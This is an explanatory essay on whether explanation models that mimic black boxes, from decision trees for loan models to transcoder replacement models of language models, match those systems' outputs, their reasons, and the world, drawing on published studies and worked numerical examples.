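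Just Train Twice, the method used for LIME, fits a model, finds the inputs it gets wrong, and fits a second model that gives those inputs more weight. With neural networks as the black box, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but left the gap on the reoffending data unchanged. Gaps of one to two points remained in some cases.

They also tried changing the black box. Training the bar-exam network to be fairer cut the decision tree's average gap between groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but it made the network much worse at ranking students by their chance of passing (its AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.62). On the intensive-care data, removing every feature that carried information about sex reduced the gaps to between 0 and 0.6 points. But the new black boxes predicted death for only about 3% of patients, which again makes agreement easy.

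To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees the black box's prediction and an explanation of it. Average fidelity was 85%, and they varied how far the two sexes were from that average. The officer's chance of a correct decision was:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Black box is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Black box is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

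In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in the accuracy of decisions. The researchers estimate that, with 60,000 applicants a year, unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions. This result follows almost directly from the table. If the black box is right 90% of the time, a poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.2 points, and the simulation only distributes that loss between the sexes. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews, but the researchers assumed the figures for poor ones. They acknowledge that only studies with real decision-makers could confirm the effect.

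Measuring fidelity separately for each group is more reliable, but it requires enough cases in each. A random test set of 1,000 applications would include only about 50 people over 65, and by Hoeffding's inequality the margin of error on their fidelity would be 19 percentage points. Reducing it to five points requires about 740 older applicants, or nearly 15,000 applications drawn at random. The analyst can instead collect 740 applications from older people, have the lender's model label them, and give the group its true weight of 5% when she calculates the overall score.

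## Can a model with high fidelity be a poor guide to the world?

A tree with perfect fidelity repeats every mistake of the lender's model, so it predicts badly if that model does. A tree with less than perfect fidelity can predict noticeably worse than the lender's model, or better, but its fidelity limits the size of the difference.

### How far apart can the two accuracies be?

Suppose that the lender's model has an accuracy of 85% and the tree a fidelity of 92%, both measured on the same loans. On the 92% of loans where the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so these loans cannot create a difference in accuracy. On the other 8%, one predicts repayment and the other default, so exactly one of them is right. Let *u* be the share of all loans on which only the lender's model is right, and *v* the share on which only the tree is right. If *F* is the fidelity and *A* stands for accuracy,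 then

$$u+v=1-F\qquad A_{\text{tree}}-A_{\text{model}}=v-u$$

Neither *u* nor *v* can be negative, so

$$|A_{\text{tree}}-A_{\text{model}}|\le 1-F$$

The accuracies of the two models differ by at most their rate of disagreement. Here the tree's accuracy could be anything from 77%, if the lender's model is right in every disagreement, to 93%, if the tree is. The limit also holds with more than two possible answers, but then both models can be wrong in different ways, and those disagreements don't add to the gap between their accuracies.

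An analyst who knows all three scores can also solve the two equations for *v*:

$$v=\frac{(1-F)+A_{\text{tree}}-A_{\text{model}}}{2}$$

This is the share of cases in which the tree corrects an error of the black box, and the tree must repeat all the other errors. Applied to the results that Craven and Shavlik published for TREPAN, the formula gives:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Network's error rate | Share of those errors that the tree repeats |
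|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 15.5% | 90% |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.4% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 5.9% | 58% |
| Votes in US Congress | 95.9% | 7.8% | 83% |

On protein-coding DNA, the tree agrees with the network on 92.4% of all cases but on only 58% of the cases that the network gets wrong. Someone using the tree to find the network's errors would miss about two in five of them. An accurate network makes few errors, so they have little effect on the overall agreement.

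### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou called the conflict between copying such errors and correcting them the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He and his colleagues had encountered it with an algorithm they published, which extracted rules with either high fidelity and moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings. The field's standard framework listed both qualities as desirable but gave no basis for choosing between the two sets of rules.

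Zhou, who advised choosing between the two scores, named the goal each one serves. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the network is only a tool for finding readable rules that predict well. Zhou considered this the main goal, because people put up with a network's opacity for the sake of its accuracy. He would judge such rules by their accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In "rule extraction for neural networks", which aims to understand a particular network, he would replace accuracy with fidelity.

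In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley (2020) restates the argument for modern explanation methods and sees no coherent halfway point between replacing a black box and explaining it. Bewley calls it "an actively bad result" when an explanation model predicts better than the black box it describes, because this may hide the black box's limitations.

The two goals are easiest to confuse when the black box is an agent, such as a program that drives a simulated car. In an earlier experiment, Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to several driving programs and then let the trees drive. The largest trees matched the programs' actions more than 99.9% of the time on new test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a program chooses an action ten times a second, a fidelity of 99.9% still leaves about 36 disagreements an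 hour, and one of them may cause a crash. Each disagreement can also take the car into situations that the original program never met, so the tree had no examples of them to learn from. Bewley considers driving the wrong test for a model meant to explain the original program.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) still makes the same distinction. It classifies related work on tree ensembles, such as random forests, as attempts to replace the black box.

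### Eshbaugh's experiments

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, measured what a linear explanation model loses when it imitates a neural network that predicts numbers. For each dataset, he compared three models:

1. a linear model fitted to the true values
2. a neural network fitted to the true values
3. a linear explanation model fitted to the network's predictions

His "linearity score" is the R-squared between the third model's predictions and the network's, so it measures fidelity. He also calculated each model's R-squared against the true values. One dataset was an artificial wave-shaped curve with some noise. The others recorded medical insurance costs, the strength of concrete mixtures, and house values in California districts.

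| Dataset | Linear model, true values | Network, true values | Explanation model, true values | Explanation model, network's predictions (fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house values | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

On the artificial curve, the low fidelity clearly shows that no straight line can describe the network. The insurance result is more misleading, because the explanation model reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but predicts real costs no better than the linear model built without the network. Eshbaugh's discussion gives the explanation model's R-squared on real costs as 0.67, which would make it much worse than that linear model, but his results table and the average of five repeated runs both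 give 0.78. The lower figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the fidelity score for concrete to four decimal places.

Eshbaugh concludes that most of the network's advantage comes from behaviour that a linear model cannot reproduce. This is correct, but it follows largely from the choice of a linear explanation model. Ordinary regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data, so a linear model fitted to the network's predictions cannot have a smaller error on that data. If the network has learned the average cost for each kind of person well, fitting a line to its predictions gives nearly the same line as fitting one to the real costs. The explanation model could therefore hardly have kept the network's advantage, whatever its fidelity.

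The experiment shows that a high fidelity score guarantees little about accuracy. For numerical outputs, the disagreement limit means that the two models' typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error against the true values) differ by at most the typical gap between their predictions. If the network's predictions vary about as much as real insurance costs, an explanation model with a fidelity of 0.92 could have an R-squared on real costs anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.99.

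In a second experiment, which Eshbaugh presented in April 2026, he fitted the models to the middle 80% of California districts by income and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. The explanation model's errors against true house values did not track its fidelity:

| Districts by income | Fidelity | Network's typical error | Explanation model's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | $51,900 | $71,800 |
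| Poorest tenth | 0.289 | $54,800 | $67,600 |
| Richest tenth | 0.675 | $92,700 | $84,100 |

Fidelity is almost the same in the middle and richest groups, but the explanation model predicts clearly worse than the network in the middle group and better in the richest. In the poorest tenth, fidelity is less than half as high as in the middle group, yet the explanation model's extra error relative to the network is smaller ($12,800 against $19,900). The explanation model may do better in the richest group because a straight line extrapolates to unfamiliar incomes more safely than a curve fitted to the middle of the range. Someone who judged the network by its explanation model would underestimate the network's errors in the richest districts, which is the danger that Bewley describes.

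### The auditor's reply

An auditor could reply that these results count against a misreading of fidelity rather than the measure itself. She needs to find out how the lender's model treats people, including those it treats wrongly, and an explanation model that corrected those mistakes would hide them from her. Fidelity was never meant to measure accuracy against observed outcomes, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* states outright. Eshbaugh criticizes the assumption that a model that closely matches a network must also have captured what makes the network accurate.

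Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) built an auditing method on this idea in *Distill-and-Compare*. They fit one readable model to a black box's risk scores and another to the real outcomes, using the same cases and features. Both are generalised additive models, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. A difference suggests that the black box gives the feature more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

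The researchers applied the method to Lending Club, a company that rated the loans it arranged between individuals. In the actual loan outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than in later years. The model of the company's scores showed the same pattern but much more weakly, which could mean that the company was slow to update its ratings. An explanation model that corrected such a fault would have described borrowers' risk more accurately, but it would not have helped anyone find the fault.

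The method needs high fidelity in the first model and high accuracy in the second. Zhou was right that an explanation model need not be accurate, but an auditor who wants to find errors still needs human labels or something else to compare the black box with.

The reply is sufficient if the auditor is asking about the black box's behaviour and the explanation model reproduces that behaviour, but the model may fail to reproduce it. Tan and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their model of the scores assigned African American defendants more risk than the recorded outcomes suggested was warranted, and white defendants less. But its predictions of the scores were typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. The researchers found signs that their data lacked features that COMPAS uses,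 so the missing features might explain some of the differences. They add that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, in which case agreement with those outcomes would not show that a score is fair.

### From the black box to the world

The auditor's reply does not help someone who wants to learn about borrowers or diseases from an explanation of a black box. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks appeared accurate, but they relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as the left and right markers on the images. These features were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

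An explanation that pointed to the markers would be correct about the networks and would tell an auditor what she needed to know, but it would mislead a doctor who read it as a description of the disease. Any radiologist would notice the problem, because markers are obviously not a symptom. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider a harder case, in which the misleading feature is how the patient is positioned for the X-ray. Suppose positioning goes with illness in every hospital researchers can test. A model that relies on positioning and one that relies on signs of disease would make the same predictions for every available patient. Both would look equally accurate, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation.

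More data of the same kind could not separate them. Researchers would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which they could get only by altering an existing image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both options require medical knowledge that neither accuracy nor fidelity provides. Oh and Jin argue that the problem would remain even if a model were right about every possible patient, because different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. Even a perfect explanation of such a model would describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from that of the disease.

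*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic. It points out that all scientific models simplify, and argues that an approximate explanation can still give insight if its users have validated it and know where it departs from the truth. Oh and Jin disagree less than they seem to, since they accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses if other evidence supports or tests them. In the loan example, the tree approves some applicants with high debts if they have held the same job for five years. Even if the lender's model does the same and predicts repayment well, this does not show that staying in a job makes people more likely to repay. The lender would have to test that separately, for instance by comparing repayment among borrowers who lost their jobs when a factory closed with repayment among similar borrowers who kept theirs.

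## Does agreeing on outputs mean agreeing on reasons?

An auditor who wants to describe the lender's model needs a tree that reaches the same answers for the same reasons, even when those answers are wrong. A fidelity score may not show whether the reasons differ.

Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants who missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. The analyst's tree refuses applicants who paid a late fee in the past year and approves everyone else. Banks usually charge a fee for a missed payment, so the two models make the same decision for 980 of 1,000 applicants. The tree's fidelity is 98%, even though the two models share no input features.

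The analyst now reverses the entry for missed payments in each of the same applications and leaves the rest alone. The lender's model reverses all its decisions. The tree doesn't use that entry, so its decisions stay the same. The two models agree only on the 20 applicants for whom the two facts had differed, so agreement falls to 2%.

| Entries reversed | Decisions that change in the lender's model | Decisions that change in the tree | Agreement |
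|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98% |
| Missed payment | 1,000 | 0 | 2% |
| Late fee | 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

The 20 mismatched applicants offer a clue, because the lender's model's decision follows the missed payment in every case. But short trees rarely match a black box perfectly, so an analyst could easily dismiss 20 disagreements in 1,000 as ordinary error. If the two facts matched for every applicant, no number of real applications could distinguish the two reasons. An intervention, which changes one feature and holds the other fixed, can distinguish them with a single application. The last row of the table shows why the other feature has to stay fixed.

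Several explanation models can also have the same fidelity. Suppose 10 of the 20 mismatched applicants missed a payment without paying a fee, and the other 10 paid a fee without missing a payment. A tree that refuses only applicants with both a missed payment and a fee disagrees with the lender's model on the first 10, while a tree that refuses applicants with either one disagrees on the other 10. Both trees have a fidelity of 99%, so fidelity gives no basis for choosing between them.

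*How Far Can Observation Take Us?* describes the same problem in a network with only four hidden neurons. The network had learned XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough to check every subcircuit, meaning every smaller network left after deleting some neurons or connections. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Testing on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range did not show which one was right. In one version of the experiment, one subcircuit did better on the noisy inputs and another did better on the out-of-range inputs.

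### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS score

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that many explanation models should not be called explanations, because a model can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. Such a model shows how the black box's predictions vary with those features, not how the black box calculates its predictions. Rudin would call these models "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and for high-stakes decisions she would replace the black box with an interpretable model.

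Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its features, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

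An invented score shows how this could happen. The score gives six points to people aged 20 and none to people aged 30 or 40, and it takes no other information. Two groups of 100 people have the same average age but a different spread of ages. An analyst fits a linear model to the scores, using age and group as features:

| | Age 20 | Age 30 | Age 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
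| People in group A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 3.0 |
| People in group B | 25 | 50 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Linear model, group A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Linear model, group B | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The linear model adds 1.5 points for belonging to group A at every age, although the score doesn't use group. A straight line can't follow the sharp drop between 20 and 30, and group membership partly makes up for this because group A has nobody aged 30. Including group raises fidelity, measured by R-squared, from 0.80 to 0.87. An analyst who chose between the two linear models by fidelity would therefore choose the one that wrongly includes group as a reason for the score.

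A linear model fitted to COMPAS scores cannot show whether COMPAS uses race. Someone able to run altered cases through COMPAS could test this by changing only the recorded race and checking whether the score changes. This is hard for outsiders because COMPAS is proprietary. Even a score that does not take race as an input can give very different results to different racial groups.

Two of Rudin's other claims are less convincing. She argues that nobody can trust an explanation model with 90% agreement because it is wrong a tenth of the time. But an analyst who measures fidelity separately for each leaf of a tree may know where it is reliable. Rudin also holds that an explanation completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original. That is true of the computation, but a single tree can match a random forest's outputs on every input and still compute them differently.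 Her point about reasons therefore applies even to an explanation model with perfect fidelity.

### When is a summary enough?

A defender of explanation models could accept Rudin's term and reply that people often need only a summary. Whether a summary is enough depends on the question. In the invented example, the linear model gives the exact difference between the groups' average scores. But it wrongly predicts that a person's score would change by 1.5 points if the record listed the other group, when the true change is zero.

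The late-fee tree is similar. If next month's applicants resemble last month's, the tree will predict about 98% of the lender's decisions, which is enough for someone who only needs a forecast. Suppose banks stop charging late fees and 30% of applicants have missed a payment. The tree approves everybody, the lender's model still refuses the 30%, and agreement falls to 70%. The tree would also mislead a refused applicant who persuaded her bank to cancel the fee and delete it from her record, because the lender's model would refuse her again.

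So a summary can describe a black box's decisions as long as the correlations in the data persist, but it is unreliable for questions about what would happen if something changed. Some of the questions it answers well do not need an explanation model. For example, an auditor can calculate the groups' average scores directly from the scores. Since an explanation model with high fidelity can appear fairer than the system it mimics, she should examine the black box's own decisions wherever she can.

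### Measures of internal fidelity

In 2019, Messalas and colleagues distinguished external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on what drives those outputs. According to DFKI's website, they usually measure internal fidelity by applying an attribution method such as SHAP to both models on the same inputs and counting how many of the most important features the models share.

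If the three most important features in the lender's model are missed payments, debts and income, in that order, a tree that ranks the same three in reverse order still has an overlap of 100%. Overlap also doesn't measure direction, so it would be just as high if a large income counted against applicants in the tree and in their favour in the lender's model. The score depends on the length of the lists as well. If each model has *d* features and the analyst compares the top *k*, two random lists will overlap by *k*/*d* on average. An overlap of 50% is therefore no better than chance for the top five of ten features, but far better than chance for the top five of two hundred.

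Rank correlation takes the order into account. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* gives Kendall's τ as an example. It considers every pair of features and checks whether both models put the pair in the same order. If *C* pairs are in the same order and *D* are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The lender's top three features in reverse order give a τ of −1. But τ gives every pair of features equal weight. With ten features there are 45 pairs, and swapping two adjacent features lowers τ from 1 to 0.96 whether they are the two most important or the two least important. τ still doesn't measure the size or direction of each feature's effect.

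Both measures also depend on the attribution method. Some versions of SHAP give some credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Such a method could rank missed payments and late fees about equally in both models from the opening example, and the comparison would show agreement where there is none.

One way to check the attribution method is to apply it to a model whose reasons are known. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, do this with a decision tree, where the true features for a case are those on its path from the top question to the answer. In one example, a tree classifies a patient as diabetic after testing glucose and number of pregnancies. If an explanation lists glucose, age and weight, its recall is 1/2, because it includes one of the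 two true features, and its precision is 1/3, because one of the three features it lists is true. The researchers warn that success on a simple tree does not guarantee success on a complex black box.

The most direct test is to change the inputs of both models and compare how their outputs change, as in the opening example. Velmurugan and colleagues see most promise in a test that needs only the black box. It removes or alters the features an explanation names as important and measures how much the black box's output changes. They note that such changes are harder to make in tables than in pictures or text. An analyst can blur part of a picture or delete a sentence, but if she removes an applicant's income, she has to replace it with another value. Her choice affects the result and may produce an applicant who could not exist.

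Changing one feature at a time can also miss reasons that are each sufficient on their own. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or gone bankrupt. If an applicant has done both, removing either entry alone doesn't change the refusal, so neither seems to matter. The analyst would have to remove both at once, and with two hundred features there are 19,900 pairs to try.

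Amparore and colleagues (2021) proposed a related test, which DFKI also lists. It finds the smallest change to the input that would reverse each model's decision, then compares the two changes. This is close to what a refused applicant wants to know, but it covers only one route to approval when there may be several.

Testing every possible change to the inputs would still not show whether two systems compute their outputs in the same way. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and both will give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Telling them apart requires intervening on their internal steps.

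### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

Many language models are available only through a service that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few possible next words. Researchers often study an open model instead and hope that their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Nobody had trained these models to mimic one another, so they are not explanation models in the usual sense, but comparing them separates agreement on answers from agreement on reasons.

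The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers calculated the log-odds of "yes" over "no", which show both a model's answer and its confidence. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. For each pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds, then did the same for their attributions. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for attributions.

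The models' measured agreement is much higher on answers than on reasons, partly because the figure for answers pools questions whose right answer is "yes" with questions whose right answer is "no". Suppose two models have log-odds that average +2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", with independent random variation of variance 1 around those averages. They have nothing in common except that both usually get the answer right. With equal numbers of each answer, the squared correlation of their log-odds is (4/5)² = 0.64 across all questions but zero within either group. Attributions are not inflated in this way, because each one is the difference between two readings on the same question.

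For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer classes. The medians over all pairs of models show the same pattern:

| Questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "Yes", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
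| "No", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models answer correctly, the gap reverses, and they agree more on attributions than on predictions. This reversal also depends on the selection, because keeping only the questions both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers their correlation. The researchers therefore present the reversal as a diagnostic alongside the overall result. Prediction agreement varies greatly with the choice of questions, while attribution agreement stays between about 0.43 and 0.56. That is well above the 0.175 they got after shuffling the attributions, and well below the 0.913 or more they got by repeating the measurement on the same model.

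When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median agreement on attributions fell to 0.168, while median agreement on predictions was 0.719. They also compared attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. Average attention was very similar across the open models, with a median of 0.904, but it explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (0.002). So two models can attend to the same sentences without those sentences affecting their answers in the same way.

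An open model can still be useful for some questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time about which passage sentence most influenced GPT-4o. Chance would give 29%, and a simple count of shared words 63%. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

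### Replacement models in circuit tracing

Researchers with full access to a language model can build an explanation model of its internal steps, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer usually contains an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each word. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

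Training followed the general method for explanation models, minimising the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitations, plus a penalty for having many features active at once. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with the imitations to form a "replacement model" and ran it on new text.

The best replacement for a small 18-layer model had ten million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test was harder than usual because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a narrow set of task prompts. Because the tests used different kinds of prompts, the two scores don't show which replacement is better.

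An agreement of 50% is too low for someone who wants to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. Then, at each layer, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. If *y* is the real MLP output and *ŷ* the imitation, the error term is *e* = *y* − *ŷ*, and the corrected output is

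$$\hat y+e=\hat y+(y-\hat y)=y$$

The corrected version, called the local replacement model, therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features capture how the original model computes its output. A transcoder that output zero everywhere would match just as well, because the error term would then contain the entire MLP output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same corrections.

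Ameisen and colleagues say that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local replacement to an approximation of a curve around one point. For example, the line 2*x* − 1 touches the curve *x*² at *x* = 1, where both equal 1. At 1.1 they are still close (1.20 and 1.21), but at 3 they are far apart (5 and 9). The researchers have to test the replacement away from the original point to find out how far they can trust it.

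### Tests by perturbation

The researchers use the local replacement to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to other features and to the answer. They then change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to an image generator, explains that the test has to use the original model because the graph comes from the replacement, so the effects of a change made in the replacement would match the graph by definition.

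One test used the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to the graph, one path calculates the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but it would not explain what happened when the researchers reversed the features for the 9. The model then answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give 92.

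In broader tests on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They then made the same changes in the local replacement and in the original and compared how the internal activations shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity of the two shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore predict effects a few layers away more reliably than effects through long chains of steps.

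In these tests, the researchers kept attention frozen in the original model too. This nearly guarantees that the direct links in a graph will pass, and it leaves out any effect that works by changing where the model attends. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of features active on the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. According to Neuronpedia, the research group OpenMOSS has since built "complete replacement models", which also replace the attention parts with interpretable components.

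### Same outputs, different steps

Matching every layer's output, not just the final answer, makes it harder but not impossible for a replacement to work differently from the original.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example using a single layer that takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate the layer on random lists, except that about 5% of the training examples were copies of one list, three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once. The training penalty on active features encourages this, because one active feature is penalised less than three.

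The outputs match on the repeated list, but they differ if the first number falls from 1 to 0.9. Only the first output falls in the original model, whereas a feature that detects the whole list weakens and lowers all three. Olah suggests training transcoders to match these responses too, by penalising differences between the two models' Jacobians, the tables that show how much each output changes with each input. This removed the memorised feature in the toy example, though Olah describes the work as preliminary.

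Cross-layer transcoders can also skip whole steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small hand-built network. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and returns "true" if exactly one of the first two is "yes" and exactly one of the last two is "yes". Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

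The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but according to the researchers' blog post, it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table that produced the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers in the original model destroys the answer, so the original relies on a second step that the transcoder lacks.

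The training penalty favours such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes, calculated as in Pythagoras's theorem. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers therefore has only twice the combined length of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would have four times the length in total. In GPT-2 small, an older language model, the researchers found more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders trained to imitate one layer each did not show this pattern. The researchers call this evidence indirect because nobody knows the true steps in GPT-2.

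In the comments on the post, one reader cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers, answering a different reader, wrote that a transcoder is supposed to teach people how the original solved the task. As in the dispute about summaries, whether matching outputs is enough depends on what someone wants to know. The lookup table is good enough to predict the toy network's answers on the 16 inputs, but it can't show whether the network works in steps or has memorised the answers, and people often look inside a language model to find that out.

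In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how much of a transcoder corresponds to anything in the original model. They trained pairs of single-layer transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, then looked for features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, some 9,800 had a close match in the other, but with a million features, only 22,000 did. Two transcoders built in the same way can therefore have mostly different features. In most of the tests, more than half of the shared features closely matched a single neuron of the original model.

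They also found that imitating a layer's outputs more closely does not always make a better replacement. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and applied a simple trained correction. This reproduced the layer's outputs less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the full model's predictions closer to the original's. When they compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's similarity to the original was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that matched single neurons reached about the same similarity on their own, and the rest reached about 0.05.

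These Jacobian comparisons cover only small changes, and the researchers don't rule out that some of the other features are real. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, they also intervened on the features themselves. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like features cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features were active on the same sums, but none had a strong effect on the answers.

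## Does higher fidelity help people understand the black box?

An explanation model can match a black box's outputs, and even its reasons, and still be too large for anyone to follow. For example, a tree with a separate path for every possible applicant would match the lender's model perfectly. But if the model's two hundred facts are all yes-or-no, that tree needs 2²⁰⁰ paths, a number with 61 digits.

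Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) point out in *RuleMatrix* that a small model approximates a complex black box badly, while a model that approximates it well, such as a tree with over 100 nodes, is not easy to understand.

### The price of perfect fidelity

In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) measured how many rules perfect fidelity takes. Their algorithm derives rules from a neural network's weights instead of fitting them to its answers. It requires categorical inputs, so numbers such as age must first be grouped into bins. The network's neurons must be ReLUs, the most common type, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron's output is therefore a linear formula within each of several regions of inputs. The algorithm describes each region by a rule and combines the rules layer by layer to find which regions get a positive answer from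 the network. In a toy example, a network that judges whether tomatoes are ripe reduces to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium-sized, or red and big.

Lal and Mithal applied the algorithm to networks with just nine hidden neurons. The full list of rules agrees with the network on every possible input. A pruned list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training case.

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in pruned list | Fidelity of pruned list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
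|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income data, gaining the last 0.8 percentage points of fidelity took more than 12,000 rules. The full list has seven times as many rules as there are distinct high earners in the training data, so storing each of those people individually would have taken less space. A shorter list with perfect fidelity may exist, because the algorithm always tests features in the same order, which splits broad rules into narrower ones.

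Pruning can remove the rules that an auditor needs most. On the nursery data, it removed only 38 rules and lowered fidelity by 1.5 points, but the pruned list matched the network on barely half of its errors. This estimate is rough because, judging by the published scores, the test sets contained only about 32 errors for the nursery data and 13 for the car data.

### Fidelity as a curve

A single fidelity score doesn't show the trade-off between fidelity and tree size. Suppose one method produces a tree with 88% fidelity at four questions and 91% at sixty, while another produces trees of the same sizes with 78% and 97%. Comparing only the larger trees would favor the second method, even for a reader who can manage only four questions. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* therefore advises against judging an explanation method by one point on the trade-off.

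The alternative is to plot fidelity against size. Lal and Mithal start with an empty list, which predicts a negative answer for every input, and add rules in order of how many training cases they cover. The curve therefore starts at the agreement rate of a constant model, not at zero. It rises steeply, then flattens. Readers can use such curves to see how much fidelity a longer list would add and to compare two methods at the size they are willing to read.

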